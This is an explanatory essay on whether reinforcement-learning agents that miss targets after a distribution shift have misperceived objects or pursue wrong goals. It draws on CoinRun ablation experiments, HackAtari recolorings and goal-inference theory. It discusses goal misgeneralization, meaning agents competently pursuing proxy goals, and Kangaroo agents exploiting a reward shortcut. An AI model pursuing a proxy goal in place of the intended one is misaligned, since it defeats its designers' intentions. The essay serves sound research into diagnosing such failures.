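# Misperception or wrong goal: why trained agents miss their target in changed environments

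## How failing to recognize an object can look like wanting something else

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, which is high when the agent does what its designers intend. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Suppose engineers use this method to teach a simulated warehouse cart to drive to a blue barrel, which stands beside the loading door in every training run. They then paint the barrel orange, move it halfway down an aisle and start the cart again. The cart rounds the shelves without touching them, rolls past the barrel and parks at the door.

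The cart would drive the same route under either of two explanations. It may have learned the wrong goal and been heading for the door all along, where the barrel happened to be. Or it may still head for barrels when it recognizes them, but have failed to recognize an orange one and gone to the door, as it does whenever it recognizes no barrel.

Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Here the function is a neural network, and the observation is an array of pixels. This array is often far coarser than the picture a human sees, so an object that is easy to see on the engineers' screen may cover only a few pixels of the observation. The repainting and the move together are a distribution shift, a difference between the environments an agent trained in and those in which its designers test it.

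Recognition is the part of the policy's computation that registers which object is present and where. Valuation is the part that determines whether a recognized object attracts the agent, repels it or leaves it indifferent. Misperception is a fault of recognition, in which the agent fails to register the object or mistakes it for something else. Saying that a cart "wants" the barrel is shorthand for saying that the barrel, once recognized, attracts it. This split is a simplification, since a network need not do the two jobs in separate places, but it is enough to state the problem.

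### The usual definition

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first explanation its standard form in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. They call the reward used in training the intended objective and the one the agent appears to optimize the behavioral objective. The behavioral objective is a proxy goal, which matched the rewarded goal in training but no longer matches it in the test, as when the door and the barrel were separated. They contrast goal misgeneralization with capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts effectively toward any goal. A cart that drove into the shelves or turned in circles would be a capability failure.

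Langosco and colleagues' first illustration mixes the two explanations of the cart's behavior. They write that an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere, and may competently navigate to the wrong position. They present this as pursuing the wrong goal, but an agent that fails to recognize the coin may still have the right goal. They also suggest that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Recognizing an orange barrel as a barrel does not fit clearly into either category.

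### Agents and devices

To make the phrase "appears to optimize" precise, Langosco and colleagues used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer can explain the same system mechanically or as if it had beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* calls a system a device when the observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by the function it optimizes. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. To compare the two kinds of description, the observer starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to update them based on how probable the system's behavior is under each.

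One test used a triangle moving through a small grid that held colored balloons. The method classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles and as an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. It also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the record of where a policy goes and what it does. They then define two mixtures, which are weighted averages over many candidate descriptions:

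$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The agent mixture on the left averages over possible reward functions R, weighting the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory by η, the prior plausibility of R. The device mixture does the same for fixed rules d. Their Definition 2.1 counts a policy as goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the test environment. Bayes' rule also gives the probability of each candidate goal, given the trajectory.

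They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate agent had one target square and headed for it by a shortest path, apart from some rate of random slips. Each candidate device reacted only to the kind of cell directly in front of it. Four scripts generated the trajectories, all from random starting squares:

| Trajectory type | What the script does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
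|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, though the goal is now elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random steps for 50 moves, unless it meets the one route it has memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

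Lower numbers in the two logarithm columns mean a better fit. For the misgeneralizing script, the gap is 15.9, so with natural logarithms the agent description is about eight million times more probable than the device description. For the random walker, the device description fits slightly better. The formalism thus separates purposeful from aimless movement, which is what Langosco and colleagues used it for.

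This check used no trained network. The script defines the misgeneralizing trajectory as a shortest path to the goal's old square but does not specify why an agent would go there. The trajectory could equally represent a policy that prefers the old square or one that cannot see the goal in its new square.

### Why a blind agent fits the definition

The cart meets both conditions of Definition 2.1. Its reward is low because it never reached the barrel, and its efficient drive to the door is much more probable for a system with a target than for one that reacts to whatever is directly ahead. This holds whichever explanation is true, because the definition depends only on the trajectory and the reward.

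The calculation also identifies the door as the cart's goal, because no candidate agent seeks the barrel, fails to see it and falls back on a habit. In the grid test, the candidates observe both their own position and the goal's, and their only errors are random slips. A cart that failed to see the barrel would therefore be counted as the nearest candidate, an agent that seeks the door. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method of Orseau and colleagues rests explicitly on Dennett's view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has a goal. A high score means that a description fits the system's behavior well, but it is little evidence of what happens inside the network.

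The cart's competent driving is evidence against general blindness, but very weak evidence against blindness to one object, especially when only that object's appearance has changed. Damage to vision as a whole produces an obvious capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The cart must have registered the shelves to steer around them, but it could have done so without registering the barrel.

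Shah and colleagues propose a stricter definition, which as written excludes the blind cart. They require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test environment while its behavior fits some other goal. If the model lacks that capability, they call the failure a capability failure. Their appendix applies this to perception with a toy flight-booking program that scores flights by cost, number of stops and whether any leg is at night. The program is capable of picking the most expensive flight, since someone could change its weights, but not the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that counts them. By the same reasoning, a cart with no feature for orange barrels lacks the capability, so its drive to the door is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

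In practice, a failure to recognize an object is harder to distinguish from a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it would perform the task well after a small amount of tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning the cart on a few runs with an orange barrel might correct a wrong preference, but it might also teach the network to register orange barrels, which it could not do before. The blind cart could then count as "capable" merely because its network learns a new color quickly.

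### Ten misses

To see how much the engineers can learn from the cart's behavior, we can compare two hypotheses, using r for the probability that the cart recognizes the orange barrel in a given test. Under misperception, the cart drives to the barrel whenever it recognizes the barrel and otherwise goes to the door. Under the wrong goal, it always goes to the door. We assume for now that it never hits the barrel by accident.

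The engineers run ten tests and the cart never reaches the barrel. The wrong-goal hypothesis gives this result probability 1. The misperception hypothesis requires ten failures of recognition in a row, which, if the tests are independent, has probability

$$(1-r)^{10}.$$

If r is 0, the probability of this result under misperception is also 1, so the ten tests don't help the engineers choose between the two hypotheses. If r is 0.2, the probability is about 0.11, and an engineer who started at even odds should now give misperception about one chance in ten. If r is 0.9, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, which effectively rules out misperception. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on r, which the engineers can't determine from the ten drives to the door alone.

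An engineer with no idea of r might treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average of (1−r)¹⁰ is then 1/11, and the probability of misperception falls from 1/2 to 1/12. Much of that drop comes from the engineer's assumption rather than from evidence about the cart, and after a repainting, high values of r may well not be as likely as low ones. Recognition of blue barrels during training provides little evidence about r, because r describes the changed barrel.

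The assumption that the tests are independent is also doubtful. A network that cannot recognize orange barrels will probably miss them in all ten tests for the same reason, so ten tests with the same paint provide little more evidence than one. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the network always recognizes barrels in the new color and a 0.8 chance that it never does. The average recognition rate is still 0.2, but the probability of ten misses under misperception is now 0.8 instead of 0.11.

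So r has to come from somewhere other than the misses, from a separate test of whether the barrel registers.

### Accidental contact and the invisible-object baseline

Real agents do touch objects they ignore. If the barrel stands in a narrow aisle on the way to the door, a cart that ignores it will still sometimes run into it. A contact rate of 30 percent might then look like a weak attraction to the barrel when it results only from the floor plan.

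In their tests with a moved coin, Langosco and colleagues corrected for accidental contact by measuring how often an agent collected an invisible coin. The invisible-object baseline is the rate at which an agent touches an object by accident when the object is not drawn. Shah and colleagues also ran an agent with an invisible coin.

If the baseline is b, a cart with the wrong goal touches the barrel with probability b. Under misperception, the probability is r + (1−r)b, because the cart drives to the barrel on purpose when it recognizes it and may still hit it by accident when it doesn't. With b at 0.3 and r at 0.2, the two hypotheses predict contact in 30 and 44 percent of tests. A hundred tests would usually be enough to distinguish these rates, but ten would not. Ten straight misses are still as strong evidence as before, because the chance of avoiding an accident, 1−b, is a factor in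 the probability of a miss under both hypotheses and cancels when the two are compared.

Contact well above the baseline rate shows that the cart detects the barrel at least some of the time and is attracted to it. Contact well below the baseline suggests that the cart detects the barrel and avoids it. Contact at the baseline means that drawing the barrel made no measurable difference to how often the cart reached it, which could happen either because the cart cannot see the barrel or because it sees the barrel and is indifferent to it. Langosco and colleagues describe the baseline as the rate for a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, one that treats the coin as invisible, but a policy that could not detect the coin would behave the same way.

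### Inferring goals from behavior in general

There is a limit to what we can learn about the cart's goal by watching it for longer, in more warehouses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general form of this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inferring what humans want, but the theorem applies to any policy. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the agent's errors. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof simply chooses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Even complete knowledge of the policy therefore does not identify the reward.

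A preference for simple explanations does not help either. If a planner and a reward fit the behavior, reversing the signs of both gives another pair that also fits and is about as complex. This second pair describes an agent that has the opposite goal and is systematically bad at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal from behavior requires "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply.

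The same policy could come from a cart that wants the door and plans well, or from one that wants the barrel and does not see it. An engineer may reasonably reject some of the planners the theorem relies on as absurd, but a planner that overlooks repainted objects is plausible in a neural network. Engineers can also open the network and alter single pixels of its input, an advantage over anyone who studies people from the outside. The theorem applies only to behavior, so engineers can still use other kinds of evidence.

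Psychologists have built a model that infers perception and desire together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, though no Mexican truck is in the scene, and that he expected to find it behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion by Bayes' rule:

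$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

Here A is the student's action, D his desires, P what he perceives and S the actual situation; B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking, and B stands for both. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgments of desire and at 0.78 with their judgments of belief. In a reduced version, where the student always knows the true state of the world, the correlations were 0.72 for desire and about zero for belief. Leaving out what the student could see therefore also worsened the estimates of what he wanted. Like the student in this reduced version, the candidate agents in the grid test of Langosco and colleagues always know the true state of the world.

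But even the full model would misjudge a blind cart, because its perception term, Pr(P | S), assumes that anything in the line of sight registers. That is reasonable for a hungry student and a truck. When he walks past the Korean truck in full view, the model does not allow for the possibility that he failed to notice it, so it infers that he hoped for something better. When a network faces a repainted object, however, whether the object registers is the question in dispute. A version for trained agents would have the object register with probability r, and researchers would still have to estimate r.

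### Why it matters which explanation is right

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the cart fails to recognize the barrel, the engineers should show it barrels in many colors and under different lighting, or give it a sharper image. If the door attracts it, they need training runs in which the barrel and the door are far apart, so that driving to the door no longer brings a reward. Training with barrels of many colors in many places would address both faults and may well be sensible, but if it works, the engineers still will not know which fault the cart had.

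The two explanations also predict different behavior from a later cart whose better camera lets it recognize orange barrels reliably. If misperception was the only problem, the cart will now drive to the barrel. If the cart had the wrong goal, it will recognize the barrel but drive past it to the door, perhaps faster than before. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. That concern applies most strongly to a wrong goal that persists when perception improves.

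A cart can also have both faults. In training, the barrel always stood at the door, so the network could earn full reward without detecting the barrel. It may have learned neither to recognize a barrel nor to approach one. Giving such a cart a better camera would not be enough to change its route.

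## A game agent deliberately blinded to one kind of object

In a 2020 experiment, we know why an agent ran into things because researchers caused the fault themselves. They took a neural network that played a video game almost perfectly and altered its weights, the numbers set by training, so that it would no longer detect one kind of hazard. Then they let it play and counted its deaths by cause.

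### CoinRun and the network that played it

The game was CoinRun, a side-scrolling platformer that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right. The stretch between them contains stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, boxes to climb on and chasms with lava at the bottom. Touching a hazard kills the character and ends the level.

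A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent that trains on enough levels cannot rely on memorized routes. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one network design on only 100 levels, it completed 99 percent of those levels but 67 percent of new ones. With unlimited training levels, it completed 98 percent of new ones.

The observation is a grid of 64 by 64 pixels centered on the character. A single frame does not show motion, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

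The 2020 team trained their own network on CoinRun for about two billion time steps. It had five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by three ordinary layers. With a few hundred thousand weights, it is very small by current standards. For each frame it produced probabilities for nine possible actions and, through the critic, an estimate of future reward. Because the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, reduced slightly for each remaining step.

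The network had no memory and chose each action from the current frame alone. This caused some of its rare failures even before anyone edited it. In one level, an enemy walked in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, hiding the saw for a few frames. The agent steered too far to the right, toward the saw, which came back into view too late for it to avoid a collision.

### Finding the part that detects buzzsaws

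The team looked for object detectors in the third convolutional layer. Its output consists of 32 network channels, each a map of how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the frame. They first calculated how much every number in these maps contributed to the critic's estimate, which researchers call attribution. If A(x) is the layer's output for an observation x, and F is everything the network does afterwards to arrive at the estimate, the attribution is

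$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x).$$

The calculation scales the layer's output up from zero to its actual value, averages the estimate's sensitivity to each number along the way, and multiplies that average by the number's actual value (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication). The results add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), so the method divides the difference between the estimate and a fixed baseline among the channels and positions.

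The team then looked for channels that mattered together. They sampled a few thousand frames and made a table of attributions, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates the rows of such a table as sums of a small number of recurring combinations of channels, with no subtraction. Because attributions can be negative, the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Each combination is a direction in the 32-dimensional space of channel values. The team named the directions by looking at the image patches that activated them most. In a version with four directions, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to either the character or enemies moving right.

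These labels are plausible, but attribution can mislead. The buzzsaw direction sometimes raised the critic's estimate at one position and lowered it at the next. The team's best guess was that when objects are correlated, the network can split the credit between them in odd ways. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. A network could add one percentage point for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and reach about the same estimate. Langosco and colleagues had similar trouble with their own CoinRun agent. Buzzsaws sometimes had positive attributions, so they looked only at the size of each attribution. A coin detector also doesn't guarantee that an agent will go to coins. The same 2020 network ran past them when other researchers moved them away from the end of the level.

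### The edit

To test the labels, the team disconnected a direction and checked which hazards then killed the agent. Write v for the buzzsaw direction, a list of 32 numbers. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes from any list of 32 channel values the part that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The next convolutional layer has a kernel, a block of weights with dimensions height, width, input channels and output channels. At each height and width, the kernel contains a matrix K that turns input channels into output channels, and the team replaced K with PK. For an input a, the edited layer then computes

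$$a^{\top}(PK) = (Pa)^{\top}K,$$

which is what the old layer would have computed if its input had contained nothing along v. In practice v fell almost entirely on one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting one channel of 32 from the rest of the network. It involved no retraining.

As far as the agent's decisions go, the edit is a loss of recognition. The third layer still responds to buzzsaws, but the signal along v stops before it reaches the layers that choose actions, so those layers cannot use it to avoid a saw, approach one or do anything else. If the agent were merely indifferent to buzzsaws, those layers would still receive the signal but give it no weight. The edit affected actions even though the team found v through the critic, because the critic's output and the choice of action depend on the same layers.

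The team ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

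Blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised the number of levels it lost to them from 37 to 1,276. Its losses from all other causes went from 36 to 29, a difference small enough to be chance. Editing the network to blind the agent to left-moving enemies instead raised deaths from those enemies from 16 to 469, while deaths from buzzsaws stayed about the same. If editing simply made the network worse at the game, each edit should have raised both kinds of death.

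Deaths from enemies moving right also rose in the enemy edit, from 12 to 97. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to react to an enemy walking left and then collided with it after it turned.

### How blind was it?

The last row of the table serves as an invisible-object baseline. The team gave the unedited agent levels in which the buzzsaws were present and deadly but not drawn, and it lost 32.20 percent of levels to them. This is what complete blindness to buzzsaws costs. The edit therefore achieved

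$$\frac{12.76-0.37}{32.20-0.37}\approx 0.39,$$

or about 39 percent of the deaths that complete blindness would add. The share of individual saws the agent missed was probably lower, since a level can have several saws in the character's path and any one of them is fatal. Repeating the procedure got the team to around 50 percent, but no further without damaging the agent's other abilities.

They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They found at least one candidate when they factored the channel values, instead of the attributions, into 16 directions. One direction responded to buzzsaws and another to buzzsaws or platforms. A buzzsaw has a round outline, a particular gray and a typical place on the ground, and a network could detect any of these separately.

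Later work on language models suggests another way that the effect of an edit can come out too small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes models in which removing one layer caused another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other parts do not need to react at all. They took four language models that judged statements true or false and varied the strength of a key internal signal, λ, from its normal value of +1 through 0 to −1. The contribution of most of the downstream parts they examined followed a straight line,

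$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here own is what part r contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is fixed. In 52 of the 81 parts γ was reliably negative, so those parts were already counteracting the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removed their opposition, which looks like repair. The death counts do not show whether anything like this happened in the CoinRun network, because they would look much the same whether a second detector took over or a part stopped counteracting the signal. The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the intact agent relied on the disconnected channel.

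### What an observer would have concluded

The edit changed only what the agent's later layers could detect. It left in place whatever made the original agent avoid a saw it had detected. The edited agent still jumps chasms, dodges enemies and reaches the coin in 87 percent of levels, but in most of the others it runs into a buzzsaw. Someone who didn't know about the edit might well conclude that the agent had learned to fear enemies but was indifferent to saws. Its ability to time jumps around moving enemies would seem to support this, because it shows that the agent's vision works.

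A more careful observer would also measure the invisible-saw baseline, which is 32 percent. The edited agent dies on saws much less often than that, so it must detect and avoid some of them, which rules out complete indifference. The agent is better described as strongly averse to the saws it detects and unaware of the others. But the observer might call it mildly averse to saws, because the death rate is an average over all saws and does not distinguish weak aversion from patchy recognition.

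Unlike in the warehouse cart example, the team changed the network and kept the environment the same, so there was no distribution shift. The edit shows that an agent can play well while blind to one kind of object, but it doesn't show how often a new color or position causes such blindness in an unedited network.

### Two misperceptions nobody caused

The unedited network also made mistakes. The team searched its games for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic's estimates implied, and found two cases of what they called hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that was not there.

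In the first case, the critic's estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, where coins usually are, and the network misidentified it as a coin. In the second, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent, again for one step. The character was gray-blue in that level and was crouching against a mottled background, and the network misidentified the character as a buzzsaw. The second case is less clear because the frame also contained a real buzzsaw and the attributions were unusually messy, although most of the drop came from the spot where the character was.

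Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect what the agent did, so someone watching the game would not have noticed either one. Normal behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent is recognizing objects correctly.

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters that begins nearly every game by chopping down a tree. They placed a brown-clothed villager under some leaves and logs and held him there with invisible blocks. In roughly 30 percent of episodes the agent punched him to death, which takes about 20 blows. Villagers who were free to move ran away, and the agent then left them alone. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but they also say that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, it was still trying to get wood, and misperception is the better name for the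 error.

### Small clusters of pixels

CoinRun requires little vision, so it is not surprising that the network mistook a background shape for a coin. The team tried to generate images showing what each detector responded to. This technique works well on networks trained on photographs, but here it produced only featureless clouds of color. Retraining the network with randomly generated artwork did not help. The team came to believe that an agent can solve CoinRun with visual shortcuts, such as picking out certain small configurations of pixels. The attributions fit this explanation. In one frame, which the team had hand-picked as an illustration, ten of the thousands of combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80 percent of the total attribution.

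CoinRun randomizes where objects appear but has only a handful of designs for each kind of object. Training therefore rewards an agent for finding a saw anywhere in a level, but hardly at all for recognizing a saw that looks different. The team expected such shortcuts to work on the narrow range of images the network had trained on and to behave unpredictably on other images.

More recent agents have similar weaknesses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on Atari games modified to be easier. Humans have no trouble with such changes, but the agents' scores fell sharply. Added difficulty cannot explain the drop, which Blüml and colleagues attribute to a consistent reliance on shortcuts. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the shortcuts lay in how the agents recognized objects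 or in what they had learned to do about them.

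## Games redrawn with new colors, textures and backgrounds

Researchers can change how a game looks without changing its rules, either by altering the whole picture or by repainting a single object. In a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure by altering the contrast of the whole picture a CoinRun agent saw. The agent then showed no competent behavior that could be mistaken for pursuing a new goal.

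A little arithmetic shows why contrast matters everywhere at once. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network takes a small patch of pixels x, multiplies each pixel by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant b. A change of contrast turns x into ax + d, where a stretches or squeezes the range of brightness and d shifts it. The filter then computes

$$w\cdot(ax+d)+b \;=\; a\,(w\cdot x)+d\sum_i w_i+b.$$

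Redrawing the whole game changes the output of nearly every filter at every position, including those the agent uses to detect chasms, walls and enemies. Repainting only the coin at first changes outputs only where a filter's patch overlaps the coin, though the change can spread in deeper layers, which combine larger patches.

### One level against new backgrounds

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, measured how changing only the background affected an agent's performance. They trained the agent on one CoinRun level with a blue desert background, then replaced the desert with other backdrops, such as a seabed or a view of space. The layout, the coin and the two moving obstacles stayed the same. The agent collected the coin in every run with the desert background but in only 34.6 percent of runs with the new ones.

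Most of the failures behind this drop must have happened before the agent reached the end of the level. The coin lay at the far right, so an agent that got there would probably have run into it even without recognizing it. Failing to recognize the coin would therefore not explain the drop on its own.

The obstacles looked the same as before, but a filter covering the edge of an obstacle also takes in some background, so a new background changes the filter's output along the outline of every object. Color did not fully explain the problem. When Lee and colleagues trained an agent with the three color channels averaged into gray, it did no better on new backgrounds, at 26.9 percent.

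The researchers also checked whether the network represented the same situation in the same way when the background changed. People played the level against the old background and against new ones, and the researchers recorded the activity in the network's second-to-last layer for each frame. For each frame from the old-background run, they found the frame in a new-background run with the most similar activity, then searched the old run for the frame most similar to that one. If the network represents the game consistently, this search should return a frame within one frame of the original. For the ordinary agent, it did so for only 18.9 percent of frames. If the coin were the only thing the network no longer recognized, frames from the rest of the level should still have matched, so this result suggests that the new backgrounds disrupted its perception more broadly.

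As a remedy, Lee and colleagues placed a layer of random weights in front of the network and redrew the weights at every training iteration. This varied the colors and textures but preserved the layout of the scene. They also added a penalty that trained the network to respond similarly to the distorted and undistorted versions of a frame. The agent then succeeded in 78.1 percent of runs with new backgrounds, and the round trip worked for 67.8 percent of frames.

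This training could hurt performance on tasks in which color matters, so Lee and colleagues also built a level with a gold coin to collect and a silver coin to avoid. The agent managed this, but they suggest that it used other clues, such as the coins' fixed locations. Choosing the right coin in such a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognizes the color gold.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to interpret. An agent had 90 seconds to collect as many goal objects as it could in a small three-dimensional maze, at ten points each. An ordinary agent scored 352.5 in its training mazes and 55.4 when the walls and floors had new styles. The researchers note that an agent can score highly just by exploring actively and recognizing the goal objects. The agent may have stopped exploring properly, or it may have explored well but walked past objects it did not recognize,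 touching a few by accident. The new styles changed most of the picture, but the score alone does not show which happened.

### Recolored Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) can change single objects in games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The games' source code is not public, so *HackAtari* overwrites the console's memory while a game is running. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns every car black. The first version of *HackAtari* offered 50 variations on 16 games, and the later study by Blüml and colleagues used more than 224 variations.

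The table shows how much some of these changes lowered agents' scores. Blüml and colleagues trained the agents only on the original games, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column gives the score from pressing buttons at random in the changed game.

| Game | Change | Original score | Changed score | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
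| Breakout | All bricks red | 391 | 413 | 0.9 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 | 1 |
| Boxing | Agent's own boxer red | 99 | −1 | 1 |
| Freeway | All cars black | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| River Raid | New game colors | 16,186 | 368 | 1,476 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 202 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 126 |
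| Kangaroo | Enemies and falling coconuts removed | 13,525 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | −21 |

The software converted each frame to grayscale and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels before passing the last four frames to the agent's network. Recoloring a game therefore changes only the shades of gray the agent receives, and two colors that look very different to a person may be nearly identical to the agent.

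In the two *Breakout* results, the effect of recoloring depended on which objects changed. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, which are the only source of points. This agent kept its full score when the bricks were made red, but lost almost all of it when the paddle and ball were. The agent needs the paddle and ball for every move, but a ball kept in play will hit bricks even if the agent doesn't aim at them. The unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the agent still recognized the bricks.

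In *Boxing*, the agent lost track of its own boxer, and its score fell to about the level of random play. In *River Raid*, where the player flies a jet along a river, all five kinds of agent tested with the new colors scored below random play. Their networks must still have been responding to the picture, but in ways that made the agents play worse than if they had ignored it.

Blüml and colleagues also trained agents that saw a mask marking where the objects were instead of the screen itself. Repainting an object does not change this mask. With masks that distinguished only objects from background, the score stayed at 96 in the recolored *Boxing*, went from 259 to 256 in *Breakout* with the red paddle and ball, and went from 7,958 to 7,850 in *River Raid*. The new colors hardly mattered when the mask located the objects for the agents, which is good evidence that the ordinary agents failed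 to recognize the repainted objects. However, the agents with masks were separately trained networks and may have learned different things.

### Changes to the rules

Rule changes are harder to interpret than recolorings. Blüml and colleagues tested 128 people on 15 games to check that their changes did not make the games harder. Scores rose on the changed versions of 13 games. Each person practiced the original game and then played it for 15 minutes before playing the changed version, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

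A change that makes a game easier for people can remove the source of points an agent has learned to rely on. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Agents learned to punch the monkeys instead, which Delfosse and colleagues found earned 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal described in the game's manual. When the monkeys were removed, these agents scored zero. Agents trained without monkeys from the start also scored zero, so that score is weak evidence of a learned shortcut. The training reward favored punching, so the behavior was not goal misgeneralization.

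### Pong with an opponent that stops moving

In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the height of the opponent's paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents depended on the opponent as a guide. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play, an agent that had been winning failed to catch the ball, although the ball looked the same as before.

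A second test leaves the opponent visible but freezes its paddle whenever the ball travels toward the agent. The ball moves as usual, and the opponent has already hit it, so the agent's task is no harder. But the opponent's paddle no longer tracks the ball while the agent has to get into position.

The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. In the *HackAtari* experiments, the average PPO score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 with the motionless opponent. Agents that trained against this opponent reached 18.1, so a network can learn to play this version well. Blüml and colleagues got a similar drop, from 18 to −15, after training for 20 times as many frames. Their agent still did better than random play and scored not far below the human average of −12 on the same version.

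A simplified model shows why ordinary training does not prevent this. Suppose the agent moves its paddle to a height that mixes the ball's height with the opponent's:

$$\hat y = c\,y_{\rm ball}+(1-c)\,y_{\rm opp}.$$

During training, the two heights are nearly equal, so the agent moves to about the right place whatever the value of c, and the reward gives it little reason to prefer one value over another. Once the opponent stops, the agent misses the ball's height by

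$$\hat y-y_{\rm ball}=(1-c)\,(y_{\rm opp}-y_{\rm ball}).$$

An agent with c near 1 is barely affected by the change, while one with c near 0 moves to the height where the opponent stopped. Different agents seemed to settle on different mixtures. An agent trained with IMPALA, another reinforcement learning method, used a more complex network and dropped only from 9 to 6. PPO agents with the two-valued masks dropped from 19 to 12, perhaps because a mask makes the small ball easier to detect.

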